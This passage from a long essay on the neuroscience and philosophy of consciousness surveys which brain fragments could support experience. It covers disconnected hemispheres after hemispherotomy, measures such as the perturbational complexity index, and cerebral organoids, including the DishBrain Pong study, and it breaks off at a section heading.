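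Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires the least cortex of the three. When someone sees an object, a first wave of activity moves forward through the brain, reaching the highest visual areas after about 100 milliseconds and the prefrontal cortex after about 150. Lamme thinks this wave is unconscious, and that experience arises when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones and begin a rapid exchange with them. Kozuch's *A new low* describes the main experiment supporting the theory. A magnetic pulse to V5, an area specialized for motion, normally makes people see a moving streak of light. If a second pulse suppresses V1 about 25 milliseconds later, they don't see the streak.

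Kozuch's working version of the theory is that simple visual content, such as colour or motion, is conscious if and only if a loop between V1 and a mid-level visual area represents it. V2, the next area after V1 in the visual hierarchy, may also have to take part. The smallest fragment that could experience motion would then be V1 and V5, probably with V2, connected in both directions. V5 alone would not be enough, because it would no longer form a loop with V1. The fragment wouldn't need frontal lobes, since Lamme takes recurrent processing to be sufficient without attention, cognition or report. But it might need a brainstem, because Kozuch adds that some subcortical background conditions probably have to hold.

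Kozuch leaves object recognition aside, so this version doesn't cover the inferior temporal cortex in Chalmers's jar. A study Kozuch cites found that communication between that area and earlier visual areas predicted whether people consciously saw a face. If the experience depends on that communication, the jar is missing the earlier visual areas it requires.

It isn't obvious why the loop has to run between whole brain areas. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* gives an unrestricted version of the hypothesis, in which any system that feeds information back from later to earlier stages is conscious. Two neurons could do that, as could A and B in the four-unit example. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) call this kind of problem the small network argument. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, made it a test that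 any theory should pass. According to a summary in *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?*, they find that many theories imply that networks of fewer than ten neurons are conscious, and they consider a minimum size or complexity arbitrary unless the theory itself predicts it.

Lamme's supporters can require that recurrence perform certain functions, which is a better answer than setting a minimum size. Mudrik and colleagues list the functions that Lamme thinks it performs, such as organizing separate features into a coherent scene. Two neurons passing a pulse back and forth don't do this. But the requirement sets only a vague lower limit, and a patch of cortex much smaller than V1 and V5 might meet it.

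A few researchers would accept even less. *Predicting Visual Consciousness Electrophysiologically from Intermittent Binocular Rivalry* reports Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels's proposal that each visual module generates its own "microconsciousness", so that V4, for example, produces an experience of colour. *Behavior in Oblivion* notes that this idea has lost support. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* defends the view that visual experience doesn't need feedback to V1. These are the most likely exceptions to Chalmers's "almost nobody". But they are claims about which parts of the cortex matter in a living brain, and someone could accept either and still think that V4 or V1 needs a brainstem.

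Stanislas Dehaene's global workspace theory most clearly implies that the brain area in the jar would not produce the experience. In his account for Mudrik and colleagues, information becomes conscious when a widely distributed set of neurons with long-range connections selects it, amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain. These neurons lie in the parietal and prefrontal cortex, among other places, and he calls the sudden onset of their activity ignition. His list of unconscious information includes anything that a region encodes while disconnected from the workspace, and activity that stays within sensory areas without setting off ignition. An excised face area is disconnected from the workspace, so what it encodes would be unconscious however strongly it fires.

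A piece of prefrontal cortex would also fail to produce an experience, because the workspace is distributed and needs something to broadcast and somewhere to send it. The smallest sufficient fragment would presumably be a network capable of ignition and at least two specialized systems that can share information through it. That could be most of a cortex or a fairly small artificial circuit. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, accepts that a healthy human brain with its full broadcast network is plausibly enough for experience, but notes that the theory doesn't determine how far this condition can be weakened. Dehaene thinks crows share the basic mechanism, so the network needn't be human, but this doesn't establish whether a workspace with only two systems and one item to broadcast would be enough.

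**Higher-order theories** hold that a state is conscious only if the brain also represents or monitors that state. The face area's activity is a first-order representation, since it represents a face rather than the brain's own processing, so these theories imply that it is unconscious when it occurs alone. What must be added to make it conscious depends on the version of the theory. Mudrik and colleagues describe "lean" versions in which the higher-order state only indicates how reliable the first-order signal is. The smallest sufficient fragment could then be a visual area and a modest monitoring circuit, which in people is probably in the parietal or prefrontal cortex.

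Other versions require a higher-order state that represents the whole content again. If that state could produce the experience without the first-order state, the smallest fragment sufficient for the experience might contain no visual cortex. Mallah's partial brain, which has lost its visual system but still represents itself as seeing, might then have visual experience. This result does not follow on versions in which the two states jointly determine the experience.

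Mudrik and colleagues acknowledge that all five theories in their comparison focus on the cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker instead places the basis of consciousness in the upper brainstem. He draws on children born with almost no cortex, who in Block's reading of the evidence may have a conscious field with little or nothing in it. For Merker, the smallest fragment that could produce experience would be a working midbrain and its close connections, and no piece of cortex would qualify alone. Birch notes that this condition is much easier to meet than the one set by workspace theory, and that Barron and Klein have used it to argue for experience in insects. But Birch adds that the case for Merker's theory depends on analogies between healthy people and people with brain damage, or between fully awake people and people coming out of anaesthesia. Anyone who doubts those analogies has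 little reason to accept the theory.

Chalmers's jar example is a problem for the more localized theories of this kind, because he also imagines the intralaminar nuclei in the jar. If we trust the intuition about the face area, we should probably trust the same intuition about a few cubic millimetres of thalamus. The example is less of a problem for Merker's proposal because a whole midbrain does much more, though it isn't clear what most people's intuition about a midbrain in a jar would be.

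Biological theories, which hold that experience depends on life, give different answers depending on which feature of life matters. If it is some property of living neurons, as Godfrey-Smith's position suggests, then excised cortex has the right material and a chip doesn't, but the theory gives no obvious minimum size. Seth instead connects experience with the way a brain regulates its living body. A face area in a bottle regulates nothing, since the pump and the nutrient solution keep it alive. On this view, the smallest fragment that could produce experience would have to include the systems that control the body's internal state, and probably a body for them to control.

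### Selecting an experience and producing one

Apart from a few views like Zeki and Bartels's, these theories hold that the face area determines which experience someone has, but that at least some of what makes it an experience lies outside that area. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, stresses that this outside contribution is more than a supply of oxygen and glucose. A brain can represent a face consciously or unconsciously, and the main open question in the field is what makes the difference. He thinks the distinction between core and total correlates tends to hide this question by treating everything outside the core as a mere enabling condition.

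Klein and colleagues compare the standard view to a Lite-Brite, a toy in which children push coloured pegs into a panel with a bulb behind it. The pegs determine the picture, but no picture appears without the bulb. A copy that matches only the core correlate of an experience is like a peg without the bulb. Copying more core correlates wouldn't obviously help, although Christof Koch and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the basis of consciousness in general is the union of the correlates of all possible contents. Mckilliam objects that if none of these correlates is sufficient alone, there is no reason to expect them to be sufficient together. On a workspace theory, for instance, a neuron-by-neuron copy of every sensory area in the brain could still lack the mechanism that broadcasts information.

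Klein and colleagues doubt that consciousness works like the toy, in which each peg keeps its colour whatever surrounds it. The same neural state might be sufficient for an experience in one context and not in another. Chalmers allows for this too, since he expects the location of a correlate to depend on the architecture of the brain around it. If he is right, an exact copy of a face area could be connected to a different conscious system and be in the state that goes with seeing a face in a human, and the resulting experience might have nothing to do with faces.

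## Do disconnected parts of living brains have experience?

Surgeons sometimes disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere and leave it alive in the patient's head, though nobody has kept a human face area alive outside the body. According to the principle of organizational invariance, an exact copy of a disconnected hemisphere, in the same state, has experience if and only if the original does.

### Islands of awareness

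Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, introduced the term "island of awareness" for what such a hemisphere might be. The term means a conscious system whose experiences are not shaped by sensory input from the body or the world, and which cannot express those experiences through movement.

A whole brain can remain conscious when it is largely cut off from the body and the world. Locked-in syndrome, in which a brainstem injury severs nearly all the motor pathways, leaves people fully conscious and often able to communicate with their eyes. The most severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, block all movement and much of sensation, so a patient can seem brain-dead. Yet some who recover remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed. The anaesthetic ketamine can also shut out the body and the world, and people who take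 it sometimes have intense and terrifying experiences.

These people's brains aren't true islands, because they can reconnect with the world, which is how we know about the experiences. But their experiences make it hard to believe that experience needs constant exchange with the outside world. It might still need a history of such exchange, which all of these people had.

Bayne and colleagues suggest three candidates for true islands: disconnected hemispheres, cerebral organoids, and whole brains outside the skull. The third became less hypothetical in 2019, when Vrselja and colleagues connected pigs' brains, up to four hours after death, to a system called BrainEx, which supplied oxygen and nutrients. This restored circulation through the small blood vessels and some functions of the neurons, including spontaneous activity at synapses. The brains showed no larger-scale electrical activity,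 but the solution flowing through them contained a substance that inhibits neural activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether an isolated brain would be conscious if its neurons could fire freely. Earlier researchers kept guinea pig brains alive at low temperatures without such an inhibitor, and signals still travelled through chains of several synapses.

An isolated whole brain keeps its cortex, thalamus and brainstem connected. Hemispherotomy, by contrast, disconnects one hemisphere from the rest of the brain, to treat children with severe epilepsy that starts in that hemisphere because it is damaged. The surgeon cuts its links to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leaves the tissue and its blood supply in place. In a hemispherectomy, the surgeon removes the hemisphere. After either operation, the child is clearly conscious and communicates using the remaining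 hemisphere. But a disconnected hemisphere cannot report anything, so researchers have to rely on measurements of its activity.

### Two measures that don't need a report

Bayne and colleagues favour the **perturbational complexity index** (PCI), which measures how the cortex reacts to a magnetic pulse. Electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response for about 300 milliseconds as an electroencephalogram (EEG). A computer estimates which patches of cortex responded and when, records this as a grid of ones and zeros, and compresses the grid. The harder the grid is to compress, the higher the PCI.

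A response scores low if it stays close to the site of the pulse, which fills the grid with zeros, or if it spreads everywhere as one uniform wave, which makes the rows nearly identical. A high score requires areas to affect one another and still respond differently.

*Dreaming during anaesthesia* summarizes an experiment that produced both kinds of low score. Under propofol the response stayed local, and under xenon it was a large stereotyped wave. None of the six people given propofol or the six given xenon reported a dream afterwards. Under ketamine, PCI stayed about as high as in wakefulness, and all six people reported dreams. The index therefore tracked experience even though people in all three groups were unresponsive.

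The index is harder to interpret in brain-injured patients. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, the index was above the cutoff for consciousness in 11 of 12 patients who had shown minimal signs of awareness, and in 4 of 11 who had shown none. Those four may have been conscious but unable to show it, or their results may have been false positives.

The **spectral exponent** is simpler to obtain because it needs only a passive recording. An EEG is a mixture of slow and fast fluctuations, and the power at each frequency $f$ falls roughly according to

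$$P(f) \approx c\,f^{\alpha},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$, the spectral exponent, is negative. If we plot power against frequency with both axes logarithmic, $\alpha$ is the slope of the line. With an exponent of −1, for example, the power at 20 Hz is a fortieth of the power at 0.5 Hz. With an exponent of −2, it is only a 1,600th. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity dominates.

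The slope steepens in deep sleep. According to *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, it also steepens as people lose consciousness under propofol and xenon, but stays close to its waking value under ketamine. The slope suits damaged hemispheres because it is based on the relative power of different frequencies, so it depends less than raw power does on how much tissue is left to produce a signal.

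### Ten children before and after surgery

The best evidence about disconnected hemispheres comes from *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, by Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), including Bayne, Seth and Massimini. The researchers searched the records of an epilepsy surgery centre in Milan and found ten children with waking EEGs from both before and after a complete disconnection. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven, and the temporal, parietal and occipital regions of one hemisphere in the other three. Six of the ten had suffered brain injuries from a lack of oxygen or blood around birth, and four had cortical malformations.

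The children were 2 to 11 years old at the first recording. The second took place 7 to 35 months after surgery. The researchers discarded every stretch that contained epileptic discharges, which left at least three minutes of quiet wakefulness per recording and more than seven on average. They then compared the disconnected cortex with the same region on the other side (the "connected cortex").

| Comparison | Slow power (0.5–2 Hz) | Spectral exponent |
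|---|---|---|
| Disconnected cortex, after surgery compared with before | Higher in 10 of 10 children | More negative in 10 of 10 |
| Disconnected compared with connected cortex, after surgery | Higher in 9 of 10 | More negative in 10 of 10 |
| Connected cortex, after surgery compared with before | No significant change | No significant change |

The two sides had similar slow power before surgery, though the exponent was already slightly more negative on the damaged side.

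The researchers compared these exponents with those from recordings of 44 children without neurological abnormalities, both awake and napping. Sleep without rapid eye movements has three stages, from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest. The connected cortex came closest to wakefulness both before and after surgery. The damaged cortex resembled N1 before surgery. Afterwards, its EEG was like that of deep sleep, with exponents between those of N2 and N3, even though the children were awake. In nine of the ten children, its exponent was outside the whole range of waking values in the comparison group.

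The resemblance to natural sleep is incomplete. The disconnected cortex produced no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of activity generated by the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than in natural sleep. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, Seth said that the state can't really count as sleep, which is a much more carefully orchestrated process.

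Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is absent or reduced. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Hemispherotomy*, more firmly described the findings as "challenging the possibility" of islands of awareness. The more cautious conclusion seems right, because people sometimes have experiences even in deep sleep. In a large survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, people woken from deep (N3) sleep reported having had no experience only about 70% of the time.

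Some details make unconsciousness more likely than the comparison with sleep alone would suggest. People woken from sleep tend to report no experience when their slow waves were strong and came without an increase in fast activity or spindles, and the disconnected cortex shows a similar pattern. Slow waves could also plausibly prevent consciousness because cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together during them, which interrupts the complex exchanges between areas that many researchers think consciousness requires.

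However, large slow waves sometimes occur in people who are conscious. *Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) lists people given the drugs atropine or tiagabine, some people having prolonged seizures, and rare cases of children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition. Scalp electrodes can also miss local activity, and the Milan recordings used only 19 of them. During disorders of deep sleep, electrodes inside the brain have detected small regions of waking-like activity that barely showed on the scalp EEG.

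Evidence from a single case points the other way. Electrodes in a surgically isolated part of one patient's frontal lobe recorded burst suppression, in which long silences separate short bursts of activity. This pattern is typical of very deep anaesthesia and coma.

The study makes it unlikely that these hemispheres have anything like ordinary waking experience. It is weaker evidence against faint or occasional experience, like a vague dream.

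### Networks that survive disconnection

Brain scans initially seemed to support the idea of islands of awareness. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, and areas whose signals rise and fall together form networks that are much the same from person to person. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports scans of two boys about three years after surgery. Blood flow in the disconnected hemisphere was about 37% of the typical level in one boy and 76% in the other, but both hemispheres still had the usual sensory and higher-level networks.

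The team also applied a statistical classifier, which they had trained to distinguish minimally conscious patients from unresponsive ones, to each hemisphere of the older boy. It gave the connected hemisphere a 0.96 probability of belonging with the minimally conscious patients, and the disconnected hemisphere 0.65. These numbers are hard to interpret because the classifier had no category for someone like the boy, who attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. The 0.65 therefore isn't a 65% chance that the disconnected hemisphere was conscious, and Blauwblomme and colleagues treat the result only as a rough indication.

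A larger study focused on the default-mode network, a set of areas that become more active when people daydream or remember. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy, eight of whom had enough intact tissue in the disconnected hemisphere for this analysis. In those hemispheres, activity in the network's areas still rose and fell together. But it had partly lost its normal tendency to rise when activity in certain other areas fell, a change that also occurs when people lose consciousness under anaesthesia.

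Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues give reason to doubt that it is necessary, since psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences. They also report that default-mode activity can persist in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. If so, finding it in a disconnected hemisphere is little evidence of experience.

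Blood vessels can distort these results too. In the younger boy, the disconnected cortex appeared to communicate with the cerebellum, although the surgeon had cut the pathways between them. This apparent link disappeared when the researchers removed a large vein's signal from the data.

A scan can't show whether the neurons are in the same fine-grained states as in wakefulness, and the same limit applies to G.K.'s active face area. A copy that reproduced only the networks visible in a scanner would be far from an isomorph.

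### Can a measure from whole brains apply to a part?

Researchers validated PCI and the spectral exponent in people who could report their experiences, at least afterwards. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020) doubt that this justifies using such measures on systems that can never report anything.

Cecconi and colleagues use body temperature to illustrate the problem. A temperature of 40 °C means that a resting woman is ill, but it's about normal for a bird. We can learn this only if we have an independent way to tell whether birds are healthy. Similarly, a version of PCI gave a score of 0.2 for slices of occipital cortex in a dish, which would indicate unconsciousness in a person. Without an independent sign of experience in slices, we can't know whether the human threshold applies to them. Cecconi and colleagues also suspect that high complexity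 is necessary for experience but not sufficient, since an unconscious network could be complex too.

In their published reply, Bayne, Seth and Massimini agree that the slice score isn't directly comparable with human scores, partly because the two come from different techniques at different scales. But they distinguish a marker of consciousness from a definition of it, just as crying is a marker of pain but isn't pain itself. They add that anyone who attributes consciousness to animals already relies on markers validated in humans. They also chose complexity partly because it might explain features of experience, such as being both unified and rich, so their case doesn't rest on correlation alone.

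This answer works better for hemispheres than for slices. A disconnected hemisphere was part of a human brain until the operation, and researchers can compare it with its own earlier recordings and with the other hemisphere. Neither comparison is possible for a slice, or for tissue that has never been in a brain. Bayne and his colleagues also say that, because their candidates consist of neurons, they can set aside the worry that consciousness depends on a particular material. That worry does apply to a chip. A high score for the complexity of the chip's activity would count in favour of experience only if its material didn't matter, so the score couldn't be used to show that organizational invariance is true.

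Colombo et al. and Bauer et al. both recommend measuring PCI in disconnected hemispheres, but neither team did so. One practical obstacle is the risk of stimulating an epilepsy-prone brain.

### Lost arousal or lost circuitry?

Suppose a disconnected hemisphere has no experience. It may lack some of the circuitry that experience requires, or it may have the circuitry but nothing to wake it up. Which of these is true matters a great deal for whether a copy of the hemisphere could have experience.

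The surgery also cut the connected hemisphere off from the other half of the cortex, but this hemisphere kept its connections to the thalamus and brainstem, and its activity didn't slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex. In ordinary sleep, slow waves appear when the brainstem's activating systems reduce their chemical signals to the cortex, so we'd expect similar waves in cortex that no longer receives those signals.

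Animal experiments show that the size of a disconnected piece of cortex also affects its activity. Timofeev and colleagues cut the connections beneath small areas of cortex. A 10 by 6 millimetre piece was mostly quiet, with a burst of activity roughly every 10 to 30 seconds. A 30 by 20 millimetre piece had slow waves about once a second, probably because it contained more neurons that could excite one another. A disconnected human hemisphere is much larger still, but it also produces slow waves. Massimini told Scientific American that this is the cortex's default state whenever it is disconnected.

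A disconnected hemisphere is much like the pair of units in the four-unit example whose input is always 0. The EEG findings therefore apply to a copy that similarly lacks input, but not to one that receives the signals a waking cortex normally gets.

Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace the missing input and restore some form of consciousness. Whether it could depends on whether the structures that supplied the input only cause consciousness or are part of its physical basis, a distinction Block also draws, and the answer may differ between structures. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the brainstem's activating systems might only adjust how excitable the cortex is, which a drug could do instead. But some parts of the thalamus, and perhaps the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, might be part of the physical basis of consciousness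 because they connect distant cortical areas.

The Milan study is little evidence that a simulated hemisphere lacks experience if its neurons are as excitable as a waking person's. A disconnected hemisphere that stopped producing slow waves when stimulated, but still had a low PCI, would be much stronger evidence.

### Parts that stay connected

The other hemisphere of the same patients shows how much part of a brain can do while it is still connected to the brainstem and body. Of the people in Bauer and colleagues' study, 22 had IQ scores, which ranged from 47 to 102 with a median of 77. People who can take an IQ test are clearly conscious, even though the test doesn't measure experience. People who have only one hemisphere left after a hemispherectomy are clearly conscious too. In the Wada test, doctors briefly anaesthetise one hemisphere by injecting a drug into the artery that supplies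 it. Colombo and colleagues cite this test among the evidence that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness.

*Hemispheric disparity theory* offers the simple explanation that each hemisphere has its own subcortical regions and full range of cortical areas, from sensory to general-purpose. A single hemisphere is therefore more like a smaller brain than like half of a machine.

These people do lose some abilities. Both boys in Blauwblomme and colleagues' study were weak on one side and blind in half of the visual field. But the losses depended on what the missing tissue had done, and there is no sign that the rest of their experience became half as vivid. Many of these patients had brain damage from an early age, so the healthy hemisphere had time to take over some functions. An adult who suddenly lost a healthy hemisphere would probably lose more abilities.

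Split-brain surgery cuts the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, but leaves both sides connected to the brainstem and body. In the best-known result, described in *Illuminating consciousness*, patients can't name an object shown only to the right hemisphere, because the information doesn't reach the language areas on the left. Blauwblomme and colleagues summarize the research as showing that one hemisphere isn't conscious of what the other perceives, although patients still experience themselves as a single person. Researchers disagree about whether such a patient has one stream of experience or two. Either way, the operation changes how experience is organized while removing hardly any tissue.

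A split-brain patient's right hemisphere takes part in waking life, while a child's disconnected right hemisphere produces slow waves, even though the two can contain similar amounts of cortex. The comparison is imperfect because the disconnected hemisphere was usually damaged beforehand, but the loss of subcortical connections seems to matter more than the amount of cortex.

The cerebellum is an even clearer case. It contains roughly four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain, but a few people are born without one. They usually learn to walk and talk late and have trouble with balance, coordination and speech, often with some cognitive difficulties. Still, they hold conversations and describe what they see and feel, and nothing suggests that they have only a fifth of the usual experience. Their brains may have adapted during development, though adults who lose much of the cerebellum to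 disease or surgery also remain conscious.

One common explanation is that the cerebellum consists of many small circuits that work largely independently, while areas of the cortex interact constantly. Even if that explanation is wrong, we can't estimate a copy's experience by counting its neurons, because an exact copy of a cerebellum would contain most of a brain's neurons and might have no experience.

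## How much of a brain's organization does a cerebral organoid share, and could it have experience?

Researchers grow cerebral organoids from stem cells, so unlike a child's surgically disconnected hemisphere, an organoid has never been part of a working brain. We therefore can't treat it as a surviving piece of a conscious system.

### How researchers grow organoids

To grow a cerebral organoid, researchers often turn skin or blood cells back into stem cells, which can become any type of tissue. The stem cells multiply into a small ball, which organizes itself into structures that resemble parts of an early brain. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. In the guided method, researchers add molecules that push the cells towards a particular region, such as the cortex or the thalamus.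 In the unguided method, they let the cells develop by themselves, and a single organoid often contains tissue from several regions.

Some researchers call unguided organoids "whole-brain organoids", which is misleading. As Croxford and Bayne explain in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (2024), cell types appear in random places and proportions, the same region can form twice, and other regions may not form at all. Many laboratories prefer guided organoids because they are easier to reproduce, although each one models only one region.

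*Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest organoids contain tens of millions of neurons and are about the size of the nail on a little finger. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly a thousand times as many. The most advanced organoids have more neurons than a cockroach but fewer than an adult mouse. Neuron counts are a poor guide to experience, since the cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons but seems to contribute little to consciousness. The structures organoids lack probably matter more. They have no cortex with two matching sides and distinct lobes. Most also lack blood vessels, which limits how large they can grow, and microglia, the brain's immune cells. *The Ethics of Cerebral Organoid Research* (Sawai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) states that organoids had so far reproduced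 only local structures of the nervous system.

Researchers can make up for some of this by fusing organoids of different regions into an **assembloid**. In 2019, Xiang and colleagues fused thalamic organoids with cortical ones, and nerve fibres grew in both directions between them. This matters because losing the thalamus and brainstem seems to put a disconnected hemisphere into its sleep-like state. In 2025, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford joined four organoids, which modelled sensory neurons, spinal cord, thalamus and cortex, into a single pathway. When the researchers applied capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, to the sensory end, activity travelled along the pathway to the cortical end. The same year, a team at Johns Hopkins reported a multi-region organoid with six to seven million neurons and the beginnings of blood vessels.

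These assembloids have some of the right parts in the right order, but the fibres between them grew in a dish, without a body or behaviour to shape which connections survived.

### The comparison with premature infants

Much of the debate about organoid consciousness goes back to an experiment by Alysson Muotri's laboratory in San Diego. In *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development* (2019), Trujillo, Gao and colleagues grew guided cortical organoids for ten months. After one month, more than 70% of the cells were progenitors, which divide to produce other cells. At three and six months, most were glia and excitatory neurons, and the organoids had formed concentric layers containing neurons typical of the upper and lower cortex. Inhibitory neurons appeared last and made up about 15% of the neurons at ten months.

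The team made weekly recordings from organoids placed on grids of 64 electrodes. At two months, the organoids were mostly silent, with a burst of activity about every 20 seconds. From four months, each burst contained a faster rhythm of two or three waves per second. A drug that blocks inhibitory signals stopped this rhythm but not the bursts, so the rhythm depended on how excitatory and inhibitory neurons affected each other. By ten months, the bursts came at nearly random intervals.

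The brains of premature infants also alternate between bursts and silence. Trujillo and colleagues took a public dataset of EEG recordings from 39 premature infants and chose 12 features they could also measure in organoids, mainly the number, length and spacing of bursts. They trained a statistical model to predict an infant's age from these features, then applied it unchanged to eight organoid cultures. Its predictions were poor for organoids younger than about 25 weeks, but after that the average predicted age rose with the organoids' real age. The predictions showed no such trend for mouse neurons, flat layers of human neurons or cultured cells from fetal brains.

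This is good evidence that some features of early brain activity develop on schedule without a body or senses, but much weaker evidence of experience. The model used only a dozen features, and some changed differently with age in organoids than in infants. Trujillo and colleagues write that they "do not claim functional equivalence" between an organoid and even a newborn's cortex.

We also don't know whether premature infants are conscious during these bursts. They are rarely awake, with wakefulness making up as little as 2% of preterm life according to *Emergence of mature cortical activity in wakefulness and sleep in healthy preterm and full-term infants*. Similar bursts can also have different causes. Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability in preterm human neonates*, still describe the mechanism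 of the infants' bursts as unclear. The small areas of animal cortex that Timofeev and colleagues isolated also burst every 10 to 30 seconds, so a young organoid's rhythm isn't unique to developing human brains.

### Neurons that play Pong

An organoid normally receives almost no input, so its output makes no difference to what it receives. Several experiments have created this feedback loop artificially. In the most famous, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) used a system called DishBrain to train neurons on a version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*). Wood and colleagues call these cultures organoids, but they were flat layers of cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells. Each culture began with about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023).

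Eight electrodes delivered pulses to a "sensory" area of the culture, and the location and frequency of the pulses indicated where the ball was. Activity in different "motor" areas moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. Kagan and colleagues expected the neurons to settle into activity that avoided the unpredictable signals, based on the free energy principle, a theory that self-organizing systems act to reduce surprise.

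The team compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. Over 239 sessions with living cultures, the average rally became longer, and by the end it was longer than in 160 control sessions. The controls included electrodes with no cells on them and cultures that received no information about the ball. The human cultures started worse than the electrodes without cells.

In another 486 sessions, the researchers varied what happened after a miss. Rallies didn't lengthen significantly over a session if the stimulation simply paused, or if the ball bounced back and play continued. Even with the full feedback, the cultures showed no significant improvement from one day to the next over three days. The neurons adapted to the game within minutes, but there is little sign that they retained the improvement. A later study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in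 Biological Neural Cultures*, compares how DishBrain cultures and artificial systems learn by trial and error, but the results don't tell us which of them has experience.

Kagan and colleagues used the word "sentience" in the original title, defining it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers objected to the word in a letter to the same journal, and Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. When the study appeared, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses" (Science Media Centre, 2022).

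Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary, technical sense. In the same literature, "surprise" is a measure of information and "beliefs" are probability distributions. They suggested that future papers include glossaries. They had defined the term, but most readers take "sentience" to involve feeling. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* notes that some people use the word so broadly that it includes plants. A system that is sentient by the Pong study's definition might have no experience.

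Unlike a fragment fed by a recording, the Pong cultures receive live feedback, so a change in their activity changes what they receive next. But that feedback comes from a video game, which is nothing like the rest of a brain, and the neurons connected to one another in whatever way they happened to grow.

### Complexity in cultured tissue

The perturbational complexity index doesn't require a report or a body, so it looks like a natural test for organoids. In *‘Consciousnessoids’*, the philosopher Andrea Lavazza proposed using it this way and argued that research could make progress even if the results were always negative.

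In 2021, Colombi and colleagues adapted the index to flat cultures of cortical neurons and added carbachol, a drug that imitates one of the chemical signals that keep a brain awake. The cultures' spontaneous activity became much more complex, but the complexity of their response to stimulation rose only moderately, unlike in slices of cortex. The researchers suggested that the cultures might lack the right circuit architecture. If so, a randomly connected network needs more than this chemical signal to respond like a waking cortex.

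The irregular bursts of Muotri's older organoids don't show that these organoids would score any higher. The index is meant to detect how neurons affect one another, and neurons that fired at random would be irregular too. Croxford and Bayne point out that even a high score would be hard to interpret, for the reason Cecconi and colleagues gave about slices.

### Is an organoid an isomorph of anything conscious?

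The principle of organizational invariance would imply that an organoid was conscious if it had the same fine-grained organization as a system we knew to be conscious and was in a corresponding state. The evidence for a match is that organoids have cells and activity similar to a brain's, and partly similar layers. But none of these similarities is a match in how the parts depend on one another, which is what the principle requires.

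The pair of units A and B from the four-unit example illustrates the difference. If the outside input is always 0, each unit copies the other's previous state:

$$A' = B, \quad B' = A$$

If A is on at the start, the pair alternates between 10 and 01. Now take two units that ignore each other, each of which simply reverses its own state at every step:

$$A' = 1 - A, \quad B' = 1 - B$$

This pair also alternates between 10 and 01, so recordings of the two pairs would be identical, as would any statistic based on them. A model that compared only the timing of their activity would therefore score them as a perfect match. But if we switch off whichever unit is on, the first pair stays silent for good, while both units in the second pair come on at the next step.

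Similar ingredients are also very unlikely to produce the same wiring by chance. A set of just 1,000 neurons has 999,000 possible one-way connections. If exactly a tenth of these exist, there are about $10^{141,000}$ ways to arrange them, or more than $10^{138,000}$ if we ignore which neuron is which. Development makes some patterns far more likely than others, but nothing in the dish steers the tissue towards the pattern in any particular person's brain.

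An organoid is therefore a fragment of a brain only in a loose sense. It is smaller than a brain and has fewer regions, but nobody made it by leaving parts out of an original brain. Its neurons are real neurons, so it isn't partial in detail. As far as anyone knows, no other system shares its fine-grained organization. The transfer argument implies that if an organoid has experience, an exact chip copy would have the same experience, but the argument doesn't help us find out whether the organoid has any.

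Experience may depend only on broad features of the brain's organization, not on the details of single neurons, since people are all conscious even though their brains are wired differently. An organoid might share those broad features with part of an infant's cortex. But we would still need to know that this part has experience by itself, and the evidence from disconnected hemispheres gives us little reason to think it does. A coarser description also fits more systems, including some that nobody takes to be conscious.

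The principle makes matching a conscious brain's organization sufficient for experience but not necessary, so an organoid's failure to match isn't evidence that it lacks experience. But without a match, anyone who thinks an organoid is conscious has to argue from the biology it shares with us or from a theory of consciousness.

### The argument from shared biology

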